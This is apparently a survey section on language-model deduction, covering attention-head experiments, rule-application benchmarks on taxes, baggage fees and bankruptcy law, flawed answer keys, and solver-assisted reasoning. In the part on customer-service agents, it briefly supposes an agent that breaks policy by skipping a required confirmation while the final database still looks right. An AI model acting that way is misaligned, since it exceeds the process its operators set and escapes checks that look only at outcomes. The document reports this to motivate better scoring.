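A reasoning step can be correct and still contribute nothing. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) drew graphs showing how the claims in a text derive from one another. They used language models to extract the claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and link each one to the claims it followed from. When a derivation needed a premise missing from the text, the graph included a placeholder to mark a possible unsupported fact. A program checked the claims against the puzzle's solution.

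They applied this to texts by three open reasoning models on Tents, a grid puzzle. In 35 correct texts, an average of 43% of the claims supported the solution, directly or through other claims. In 10 failed texts on puzzles of the same sizes, the share was 33%. The failed texts also contained more claims (256 against 168), and a smaller share of them were true (78% against 90%). Their first false claim came about half as far into the chain of derivations as in the correct texts.

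Longer texts mostly contained more checking. In texts that restated their claims more often, the reasoning was slightly more focused on the solution, though the correlation was weak (0.27). Berdoz and colleagues suggest that repeating key facts may help to anchor the reasoning.

The extracted links between claims are less reliable than the extracted claims. In a manual check of 200 derivations, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others were missing a premise. A premise that the extraction missed looks the same as one that the model never derived, so these graphs probably overstate the number of unsupported facts.

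### Earlier entries that crowd out later ones

Models may lose track of facts partly because similar statements appear nearby. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) studied this with lists of changing values. A patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge, so the current value is 125. The lists had 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", each with 3 to 400 successive values, and entries from different categories were mixed together. The model had to give the last value in each category.

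Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only a little.

Accuracy also depends on how many categories the model has to track. In another experiment, Wang and Sun varied this number while keeping the list the same length. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46.

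Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar lists and asked for either the first value or the latest. Average accuracy on first values fell from 96% with 50 values per category to 25% with 300. On latest values, it fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Every model resisted interference from other values better when recalling first values. The reasoning model o1 recalled first values perfectly even with 300 per category, but ranked 35th out of 39 on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at both.

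Wang and Sun found that larger models were less affected by old values, while Chattaraj and Raj found almost no such relation for the latest values. Wang and Sun also found that models invented values when the lists were very long, but these were less than 1% of the errors in Chattaraj and Raj's later study.

These lists are only a partial model of deduction. Under fixed Horn rules, a derived fact stays true. Once Mira has a youth card, no later step replaces it, so recalling a first value is the closer parallel, and the models did that much better. A derived fact also rarely has 50 competing statements with the same wording.

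The parallel is closer when facts change, as when a disk moves in the Tower of Hanoi or an official corrects Mira's age. It also holds for assumptions. A model that tries Case 1 and rejects it should stop using everything it derived from Case 1, but those lines remain in the text. Li and colleagues found that Qwen resumed deriving results from a rejected assumption in 48% of the ZebraLogic texts and 82% of the 24 Game texts. Most of these branches were dead ends, and the model rarely wrote that it was reopening one. This pattern fits interference, but the model may instead not have checked what it had rejected.

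Deleting old text helps, which also suggests that clutter is part of the problem. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Free()*, added a module that lets a model remove useless passages from its reasoning as it goes. Accuracy rose by 3.3% on average over strong reasoning models. On long tasks where the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had scored 0%, accuracy with the module was about 50%. Some of the gain may have other causes, however. For example, shorter text leaves more room for the remaining steps.

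### What written reasoning can prove

All of this evidence relies on the text being a record of the deduction, but a model may reach its answer in another way. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. They took correct solutions that a model had written, altered one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. For example, if a model writes that Mira has a youth card and the experimenter changes this to "no youth card", an answer that depends on the text should change.

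After an alteration, Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration explained little of this difference. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from the hard set, 64.5% of the answers became wrong.

On easy problems the model could recover the answer without the altered step, either by recomputing it from the question or by a shortcut, but on hard problems it relied on what was written. This fits the theory that written steps serve as memory, and suggests that losing facts in the text matters most in long deductions.

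The alterations were artificial, and the three models tested were small. A model with reasoning training, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, carried fewer of the errors through to its answer. It is also unclear how often the models noticed the change. The share of recoveries that ignored the error without comment ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the model that judged the texts. Human reviewers agreed completely on which answers were wrong because of an error, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the main result.

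Some of the four failures are easier to detect from the text than others. A contradiction is visible to any reader, whatever the model computed internally. A missed fact is harder to establish, because a model can combine two rule applications and write only the second conclusion. Similarly, a model may have correctly derived a fact that appears unsupported without writing down the derivation. Finding out how a later step uses an earlier one through attention requires experiments on the network itself.

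Outsiders can't do even this for many of the strongest models, because companies usually do not release the full reasoning of closed models. Berdoz and colleagues therefore built their graphs only for open ones. A summary of the reasoning may leave out the step in question. Outsiders have to test closed models indirectly, for instance by deleting Mira's age from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

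## What happens inside the network when a rule is applied

Researchers can record and change an open model's internal activity while it reasons. Most of this work concerns attention heads. Each layer has several, and each head copies information to the current token from the earlier tokens that best match it. Ablation means switching off chosen heads, usually by replacing their output with zeros or an average, and measuring what the model can no longer do.

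Patching is a more precise version of the same idea. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether Mira is a student, and copies one attention head's activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first prompt's answer, that head carries information about the detail.

### One rule per layer in small networks

Researchers have found the clearest mechanisms in tiny networks trained on a single task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The network received a shuffled list of links and had to write the path from the root to a goal. Each link works like a rule with one condition. The network solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

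The network had learned backward chaining. Its first layer stored each link's starting point alongside its end point, and each later layer moved one link up from the goal. On the fare policy, one such layer would move from "pays half fare" to "holds a youth card". To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with the same head's output on another tree that had the same node at that height. The network did almost as well as before on paths of up to five links, the most that its remaining five layers could climb.

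For longer paths, the network also climbed from other nodes in parallel, stored these partial paths at tokens it no longer needed, and joined them. It supplemented this with a rule of thumb that favoured nodes with further links below them. The network therefore had a real deductive procedure that worked only up to a fixed depth.

Networks do not always learn such a procedure straight away. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer network on prompts with five separate two-step chains. At first the network guessed among the five possible end points. After about 800 training steps, it switched abruptly to a mechanism in which the second layer finds the middle item of the right chain and the third layer finds its end point.

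Llama 2 (2023) seemed to be stuck at the guessing stage. Adding one irrelevant chain to the prompt halved the probability it gave to the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain, it could also handle four. This suggests it had learned the same mechanism, though the evidence comes from its answers, not its attention heads.

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked inside ordinary pre-trained models. A typical problem says that A or B implies C, that D implies E, and which of A, B and D are true, then asks about C. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, they found 13 important heads in four groups:

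- Some find the rule whose conclusion matches the question.
- Others carry that rule to the place where the answer will begin.
- A third group attends to the facts that the rule needs.
- The last group picks the fact that the model writes first.

This is again the order of backward chaining. The researchers then gave all heads except these 13 the activity they would have had for a different question. The 13 heads alone preserved 94% of the model's preference for the right first word. Leaving out any one group of these heads reduced the preference to 17% or reversed it.

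Gemma did little of this work before it reached the question. Three-layer networks that the researchers trained on the same task already had a partial answer by then, and their steps were harder to separate. A mechanism found in a tiny specialised network may therefore be a poor guide to how a pre-trained one works.

### Heads that choose the next rule

Hong and colleagues analysed only the first word of the answer. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied whole written derivations in five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their synthetic puzzles had 8 to 18 facts and rules about letters, such as "If O, A then F". The prompt included solved examples for the model to imitate. In each step of a derivation, the model lists the known facts, selects one or two of them, names a rule and adds the conclusion.

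The researchers first fed four of the models correct derivations and recorded the probability each model gave to each token. Most of the uncertainty was about which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. Once these choices were given, the models were usually confident about the conclusion. This agrees with the experiments on family relationships, where GPT-4 applied single rules well but had trouble selecting them.

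To find the heads behind each choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts with different correct choices. In one pair, they moved the content of Rule 3 to Rule 2, so the model had to cite a different number. They then patched one head at a time and calculated

score = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is the model's preference for "3" over "2" in that run. A head that fully restores the original preference scores 1, and one that has no effect scores 0.

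Reading heads are those that mattered when patched at the altered text, and decision heads are those that mattered when patched just before the choice. In every model, the reading heads were mostly in earlier layers. For each choice, patching the top 3% of heads at the decision point (30 of 1,024 in Llama 3.1) restored nearly all of the preference for the right fact or rule, and roughly 60–85% for the choice of whether to add another fact. Patching one head in Llama restored over 30% of the preference for the right rule.

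Most groups of reading heads restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that several heads read the same information, so others can compensate when some are missing.

### Correct format, wrong logic

Next they switched off the top five heads for each kind of reading and decision (eight in phi-4, which has more heads), about 3% of all heads. The table shows how four models then performed on the synthetic puzzles, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. "Format" is the percentage of outputs in which every line followed the template, whatever its content. Accuracy is the percentage of correct steps on the synthetic puzzles and of correct final answers on the other two.

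| Model | Synthetic: format | Synthetic: accuracy | ProofWriter: format | ProofWriter: accuracy | PrOntoQA: format | PrOntoQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 | 0.1 | 94.2 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| phi-4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 99.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 100.0 | 0.3 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 33.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

With all attention heads active, Llama got about 50% of the synthetic steps right and Qwen 3 8B about 65%. Guessing would score 33% on ProofWriter and 50% on PrOntoQA. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

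Llama and phi-4 kept the format but no longer reasoned correctly. In one PrOntoQA problem, phi-4 correctly began with the fact that Rex is a jompus. It then cited Rule 1, which says that each numpus is fruity, and concluded that Rex is a numpus. It went on citing the rules in numerical order up to Rule 7 and invented the categories "pmpus" and "lmpus". It still added each new category to its list of known facts, so recording derived facts seems to depend on different heads from choosing the rules. Llama, by contrast, scored zero on PrOntoQA because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens and never gave an answer.

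The separation did not hold for Qwen 3 4B, which lost the format on all three data sets, or for Qwen 3 8B on the two English ones. Some of the heads may also help to produce the format in these models. But when the researchers switched off only the heads that read the selected fact and choose the rule, about 1% of all heads, all four models kept the format in every synthetic puzzle. Step accuracy was 8.4% for phi-4 and below 1% for the other three.

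These heads are also used for tasks other than logic. Switching off all three sets lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though much less than on the logic tests. The effect varied between models.

### How one written step influences a later one

A model can choose a rule correctly and still lose the conclusion many steps later. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, measured how strongly each part of a long text influences later parts. For a later token t and an earlier token k, the influence in one head is

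influence = |attention from t to k × gradient|

The gradient measures how much the model's prediction of token t would change if that attention changed slightly. Xu and colleagues averaged this over heads, converted it to shares, and then averaged over all the tokens in each pair of steps to map how much each step depends on the question and on every earlier step.

Xu and colleagues compared the right and wrong answers that open reasoning models gave to the same prompts. In the early layers, wrong answers drew mostly on the step in progress and its neighbours, and little on the question or the first steps. They call this "shallow lock-in". In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster in wrong answers, and the final summary drew mainly on itself and the last few steps. They call this "deep decay".

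The repair, StepFlow, changes the network's activity as it writes, without retraining. In the first quarter of the layers, it raises attention to the question whenever that attention falls below a floor of at most 15%. While the model writes its summary, StepFlow raises attention to the reasoning in the same way. In the last quarter of the layers, it adds a small average of each step's internal values to the start of the next step.

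The repair raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 63.8% to 70.6% on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The repair needed about 35% more computation, but using the same extra computation for longer reasoning gave only 65.0%. The gain from the repair was 11.8 percentage points on the 2025 problems and 1.9 on the 2024 problems.

In one problem, the model correctly derived 300 cos θ − 468 sin θ and 24 cos θ + 36 sin θ, and then had to add them. It left out the 36 sin θ, which it had already derived and written down, so it used −468 instead of −432 as the coefficient of sin θ and answered 593 instead of 540. With StepFlow, it kept the term and answered 540.

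Xu and colleagues classified the errors that StepFlow corrected in two of the models. About 38% were forgotten premises, 34% were intermediate results that the model had failed to carry forward, and only 10–14% were conceptual mistakes. These shares rest on few cases, because the two competitions have only 60 problems in total and the models already solved most of them. The classification may also be unreliable, since in one published example the repaired model calculates 0.83 and picks the option listed as 0.75, which the paper marks as correct.

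StepFlow can also preserve a mistake. In another problem, the model dropped an absolute value early on, and StepFlow carried the wrong result through to the end.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) gives separate evidence that later reasoning steps depend on particular earlier ones. It identifies "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few sentences of the reasoning. Different receiver heads usually focus on the same sentences, and switching off receiver heads lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads.

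### Cause and effect

Ablation shows that a model's performance depends on certain heads under the conditions of the test, but the MMLU results show that those heads do more than apply rules. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the drop in performance may have nothing to do with rules, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Patching is less prone to this problem because it uses activity that the model itself produced. With either method, a head with no measured effect may still matter, since other heads may compensate for it.

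StepFlow's success is better evidence of cause than the influence maps, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may keep returning to its last few steps as a result. The case is stronger because the gain shrank when the researchers extended the repair to half of the layers at each end, but they still describe the causal link as suggestive. Their tests covered mathematics, science and coding, so they don't show whether faded influence explains the unsupported results that Li and colleagues labelled in logic puzzles.

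Attention heads divide into roles more clearly in some models than in others. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on one- and two-step problems, answered directly. In all four, facts mattered most in the early layers, rules in the middle layers and the question in the late layers, even when the rules came before the facts. On harder problems, the late layers drew more on the original facts.

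The study then switched off attention heads by role. In Qwen 3, this hurt performance far more than switching off random heads. In Mistral 7B, switching off random heads also hurt performance badly, and in Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from about 60% to 55% whichever role was switched off. The study covers only problems that a model solved in both of two versions, about 75% of problems for Qwen 3 and 35–40% for the other two families, so it provides little evidence about why models fail.

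### Larger models and general rules

The largest models in these studies have about 30 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Size can change the mechanism. Hong and colleagues found the same four groups of heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but more of them worked in parallel, and some extra heads responded to "and" and "or". Outsiders can't run such experiments on closed models, so it is unknown whether those models use similar heads.

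The best evidence for a general mechanism is that attention heads found on letter puzzles also mattered for ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, which use English sentences. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the symbolic template with ordinary prose, many of the top heads stayed the same. However, the prose kept the template's sequence of steps, so reasoning in a freer style might use other heads.

The heads also explain single choices better than they explain the whole procedure. Nguyen and colleagues changed the solved examples from one systematic search order to another and found some heads that responded, but the effects were weak and the top heads varied with the wording of the prompt. Even with every head working, Llama chose wrongly in about half of the synthetic steps. Training can produce a more complete procedure, as it did in Vompa and Tammet's networks, but those too became less accurate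 beyond the depth they had trained on.

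## Applying real regulations and policies

In most of the experiments so far, a program or a researcher invented the rules. Real regulations also contain if-then rules, but applying them involves difficulties that the puzzles leave out.

| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Exceptions | An airline charges extra for an oversize bag and for an overweight bag, but a bag that is both incurs only the higher charge. |
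| Vague terms | A bankrupt person may keep an item only if it is "reasonably necessary". |
| Arithmetic | A taxpayer adds up wages, subtracts deductions and looks up the tax in a table. |
| Cross-references | A Pennsylvania statute protects uniforms "as provided by" a section of another law. |
| Finding the rules | Only some of the many tax forms apply to any one person. |

Experiments with invented rules suggest that models will have more trouble finding the right rule than applying it, and will fail more often as the number of steps grows. Tests on real rules show both patterns, along with large gains since 2024. Some of the tests' answer keys turned out to be wrong.

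### Baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) collects 95 real-world rules. Ten come from American Airlines' baggage policy, 54 from the NBA's rules on basketball contracts and trades, and 31 from US income tax forms. A single rule can be a table of fees, and the rules in one prompt can reach 20,000 tokens.

The 816 problems come in three levels of difficulty, with more bags, more teams and players, or more tax forms at each level. Programs calculated the correct answers for the airline and tax problems. For basketball, people who knew the rules wrote the cases and the answers.

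Each model received three main scores. Recall is the share of necessary rules that the model applied, and application correctness is the share of applied rules that it applied correctly. Accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer. The table shows the results of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the hardest airline problems.

| Prompt | Recall | Application correctness | Accuracy |
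|---|---|---|---|
| rules only | 85.5 | 95.8 | 21 |
| rules and one worked example | 92.9 | 96.1 | 46 |

None of the other five models, which were not reasoning models, got more than 11% of these problems right.

In the airline and tax problems, the models never applied an irrelevant rule. The basketball rules were harder to tell apart. In one case, a team's payroll was $140.0 million, just below the league's limit of $140.6 million. One exception lets teams below the limit offer a new player about $8.0 million, and another lets certain teams above it offer $12.8 million. The model wrongly applied the second exception and approved the higher figure.

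### How small errors add up

One bag is enough to show how a model can get most rules right and the answer wrong. The bag measures 36 by 14 by 14 inches and weighs 98 pounds. The passenger pays the ordinary fee for checking a bag, and three more rules settle the surcharge:

1. The three sides add up to 64 inches, which is over the limit of 62, so the oversize fee is $30.
2. The bag weighs more than 70 pounds, so the overweight fee is $200.
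3. Only the higher of the two fees applies, so the surcharge is $200.

The model calculated both fees correctly but added them together and charged $230. It followed two of these three rules. If there were five more bags and it made no further mistakes, its score per rule would be very high, but the total would still be $30 too high.

If a problem needs n rules, and a model finds and correctly applies each one with probability p, its chance of a right answer is pⁿ, assuming independent errors. For o1-preview, p is roughly recall times application correctness, or 0.82 without the worked example and 0.89 with it. Setting n to 7 gives accuracies of 25% and 45%, close to the observed 21% and 46%. Seven is plausible, since the airline policy has only ten rules. By the same formula, p would have to be 98.5% for a model to solve 90% of seven-rule problems, and 99.6% for 30-rule problems.

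The formula predicts that Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, given the worked example, would solve about 26% of the hardest airline problems, but the model solved 4%. Its errors were probably not independent. For example, a model that always gets the same one of seven rules wrong scores 86% per rule and 0% per problem. Zhou and colleagues found that certain rules caused many of the errors. Models tended to overlook rules that apply only under special conditions, such as the surcharges for heavy bags, and to misapply rules that combine several earlier results.

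Recall tracked accuracy more closely than the other scores did, which fits the finding on invented rules that selection is the harder part. A test in which the researchers added tax forms containing only zeros also fits that finding. The extra forms didn't change the calculation, but accuracy dropped markedly, while adding the same amount of meaningless text lowered it only slightly.

The researchers also had three models write a Python program for each airline problem and took the program's output as the answer, which removes arithmetic errors. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32% to 44% on the easiest problems and from 16% to 33% on the middle level. The other two models improved by similar amounts. Most answers were still wrong, because running code doesn't correct a misapplied rule, such as wrongly adding the two surcharges. The researchers did not test o1-preview or the hardest problems this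 way.

### Newer models and a faulty answer key

In November 2026, Xiao and Cai's *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reported much better results from running three current models on all 300 of the same tax problems. Xiao and Cai also checked the answer key and found 27 answers were wrong.

The error in the answer key involves one line of the tax form, which tells the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one problem, the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The program that produced the key kept the negative number and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owes $703, so a model that followed the instruction was marked wrong.

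| Model | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.3 | 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.0 | 73.3 |

In 2024, o1-preview solved about 40% of these problems with the rules alone. The wrong answers can account for at most 9 percentage points of the difference, so most of the improvement is real. The new figures come from one response per problem, so it is unclear how much they would vary if the test were repeated.

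A scoring fault in another test distorted the results far more. SARA is a set of questions about applying sections of US tax law to invented taxpayers. One version, in the legal benchmark LegalBench, came with a scoring program that deleted decimal points, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai repaired the program, the three models went from 8 or 9 correct answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91. The scoring allows an error of about 10%, though, so an answer marked correct may not be accurate enough for a tax office to accept.

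Sometimes the rules are ambiguous. RuleArena's airline problems don't specify how to allocate the baggage allowance, and a later study had to add an instruction to choose the cheapest allocation. Some of the answers marked wrong in 2024 may therefore have followed a reasonable reading of the policy. This may also partly explain why a worked example helped so much, since it showed the models a reading that the answer key accepts.

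### Complete tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the data needed for 51 fairly simple returns and asked them to fill in the main US tax form. The best of four models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the graded lines right but only 32% of the returns. If errors were independent across lines, a return with ten graded lines would be entirely right only 12% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster, as expected when one wrong figure feeds into the lines below it.

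The models often calculated tax directly from the tax rates when they should have looked it up in a table. The official instructions require the table for taxable incomes under $100,000. For an income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 got $2,789 instead of the table's $2,792. This resembles the tests in which models kept the usual meaning of "+" after the prompt had changed it, although here the models may not have had access to the table. Accepting errors of up to $5 per line raised Gemini's score from 32% to 52%.

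Bock and colleagues ran every model four times at each of five reasoning budgets, so their results also show how repeatable the answers were. They measured this with pass^k, the share of problems that a model solves in all of k attempts. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would have a pass^8 of about 43%, while a model that always solved the same 90% of problems would have a pass^8 of 90%. The scores fell steadily as k rose, so the models solved some tax returns only some of the time.

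*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on later returns from the same benchmark, for tax year 2025. The table shows the percentage of returns with no errors and, in the last column, the percentage of individual entries that were right.

| Model | Returns, no web search | Returns, with web search | Entries, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 88.6 |
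| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 89.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 84.4 |

Web search helped GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 a great deal, even though the models had the tax instructions both with and without it. They evidently needed something they could look up, perhaps a table or a figure that had changed for 2025. Han and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in entries that depended on long chains of calculation, the longest of which had 30 steps. This fits the results on long Prolog proofs, though the scale here is much smaller.

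People who prepare tax returns also have to notice what the taxpayer hasn't told them. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests this with 55 invented taxpayers, whose returns an accountant reviewed. The model receives some of the facts, a collection of official guidance and an empty return. It can get the rest of the facts only by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers exactly what it asks. As in the open-world puzzles, some facts are missing, but here the model can ask for them.

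Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64.0% of these returns with no errors in the fields the accountant had marked as important. Claude Fable 5.1 got more individual fields right than Opus 5.5 did, at 91.9%. The strongest models' errors were concentrated in a few topics. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

### Looking up the law

In RuleArena, every rule the model needed was in the prompt. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about federal taxes, airline baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals, including a small set of hard ones from each area. The hard tax problems come with about 6,000 tokens of statute, most of it irrelevant to the case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on these problems, 41.2%, when models answered in ordinary language.

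That score is an average over four attempts at each problem, but there are only 35 problems, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 57%. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain too.

In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) instead put the statute in a file that the model could search and read in parts as needed. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax problems rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. Open models got worse. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 fell from 34% to 11%, and every open model fell close to zero on the airline problems.

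The models could also run Python in this setting, so part of the gain may come from better arithmetic. Part of the loss may come from the time limit, because any attempt longer than ten minutes counted as wrong, and some open models used around 400,000 tokens per attempt. GPT-5.2's starting score of 30% is a reason to be cautious about small tests, because it had scored about 21% when answering directly in the DeonticBench study.

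Finding the law is also the harder part of professional research. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a benchmark of research questions on US corporate tax, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 77.6%, in September 2026. The best model scored 88.0% on calculation questions, but no model exceeded 74% on questions about which rules and rulings apply.

### Deciding what a bankrupt person may keep

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 9,765 generated problems about bankruptcy law, which lets people protect some of their property from creditors. The model has to work out which state's law applies, match each possession to the categories in the statute, apply the dollar limits, and then divide the allowances among the possessions to protect as much as possible.

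Which state's law applies depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. Reasoning models from 2025 were almost perfect when the person had lived in one place and slightly worse with two. With four, each of these models' scores fell by at least 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of 13 models scored above 0.63 on the most advanced problems.

Irrelevant details did more harm as the task grew. One problem mentions a savings account that is in the debtor's name but belongs to a nephew. Such details barely affected the three strongest models when they had to classify possessions or apply limits, but lowered their scores on the complete plan.

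These problems are easier than real law in one respect. Servantez and colleagues removed provisions with vague terms such as "reasonably necessary", and they either deleted references to other statutes or copied in the relevant text. Every question therefore has a definite answer that a program can mark, so the scores can't measure how well a model handles cases that lawyers would argue about.

Giving a model the correct solutions to the early steps usually helped with the later ones, but it made four of the six reasoning models worse at calculating how much property would remain unprotected. Servantez and colleagues suggest that reasoning training accustoms models to working through a problem from the start, so partial solutions disrupt them.

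Some of the loss may have a simpler cause. In 33 of the 100 problems that Xiao and Cai audited, the supplied amounts conflicted with the final answers. One problem gave $4,450 as the most the law could protect of a couple's car, but its answer protected the full $8,200. On simplified versions of 69 problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 50 with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and all 69 with no amounts. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 also solved all 69 without the amounts, but correcting the amounts made little difference to either model.

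### Agents that deal with customers

A company that uses an AI agent for customer service gives it a written policy and lets it look up orders, change bookings or issue refunds. The agent must apply the policy while a customer asks for something else. τ-bench, a widely used 2024 test that introduced the pass^k measure, sets up these conversations with a simulated customer. At the end of a conversation, τ-bench compares the company's database with the state the policy requires, as *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

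According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks in the later τ²-bench ask for something the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse, while others require a change to the database. The benchmark's telecom tasks add steps that only the customer can carry out, so the agent has to give instructions in the right order. An agent that works through the policy correctly can still fail if it acts before the customer has completed those steps.

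An agent can also break the rules and still leave a final database that looks right. For instance, it may process a return that the customer is entitled to without first asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. *CXBench* (2026) therefore scores the process separately from the outcome, and *Beyond IVR* (2026) measures whether agents carry out the required steps in sequence. The same problem arises when a model correctly answers "unprovable" through invalid reasoning, but an agent's invalid step may itself do harm.

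*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) notes that models are sensitive to wording and order here too. A company that rewords or reorders its policy manual would therefore have to test its agent again, even if no rule had changed.

Scoring programs can fail to check the policy at all. In one office task that Xiao and Cai examined, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. The official scoring program gave full marks to replies that stated the right cost, even when they got the budget conclusion wrong.

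### Air Canada's chatbot

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed. The customer had asked about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the journey. Zhou and colleagues cite the case as a reason to test how faithfully language models follow rules.

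The case shows that a customer can receive a misstated rule and spend money because of it, and that a court may hold the company responsible. We can't estimate from it how often this happens, because people who receive correct answers don't go to a tribunal.

The case is also weak evidence about deduction. Answering the question took one rule and no chain of steps, so the error may have come from the text the chatbot drew on. The conversation took place in 2022, and the tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a large language model. Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of the chatbot's answers and the policy in force when it gave them.

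## Combining models with solvers and proof checkers

A model that applies a policy has to read the rules and then deduce from them. Conventional programs can deduce without mistakes, but only after someone has written the rules in a formal language. Language models are good at reading ordinary text, so researchers combine the two. In some systems, the model translates the text into a formal language and a solver does the whole deduction. In others, the model reasons while a program keeps track of which conclusions follow, or the model writes a formal proof that a proof checker accepts or rejects.

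### Translating the rules for a solver

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, prompted a model to rewrite each problem in a formal language, ran a solver on the result, and turned the solver's output back into an answer. For if-then rules they used a notation modelled on Prolog. In Prolog itself, Mira's fare policy looks like this:

```
student(mira).
under_26(mira).
:- dynamic night_train/1.

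youth_card(X) :- student(X), under_26(X).
half_fare(X)  :- youth_card(X).
supplement(X) :- half_fare(X), night_train(X).
```

The first two lines are facts, and the third prevents an error when the program has no facts about night trains. As in the ProLoNg programs, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The query half_fare(mira) returns "true", and supplement(mira) returns "false" under Prolog's closed-world assumption.

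Prolog derives the youth card again from the same facts whenever a rule needs it, so it cannot lose the card. A forward-chaining solver stores the card with its other facts. In both cases, the answer depends only on the program, however long the deduction is.

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate problems into first-order logic, which adds "or", "not" and statements about all or some things, and passed the translations to the theorem prover Prover9. For each problem they took the most common verdict from ten translations. A deeper proof does not make any single sentence harder to translate. On 360 ProofWriter problems, the method scored 98.3% and was close to perfect at every depth from 0 to 5, while GPT-4's accuracy with written reasoning fell as the proofs got deeper.

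Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4 were more mixed. Their test included FOLIO, a set of problems experts wrote in natural English, and LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects. The last column gives the share of translations the solver could run. When a translation did not run, the system used written reasoning instead.

| Data set | Written reasoning | With solver | Translations that ran |
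|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

On PrOntoQA every translation ran, yet one answer in six was wrong, and GPT-4 did better without the solver. Since the solver does not make mistakes in deduction, most of these errors must have come from formulas that ran but misstated the text. Feeding the solver's error messages back to the model did not help with such formulas. On FOLIO this feedback raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of the answers from those translations stayed at about 80%.

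### Translations that run but are wrong

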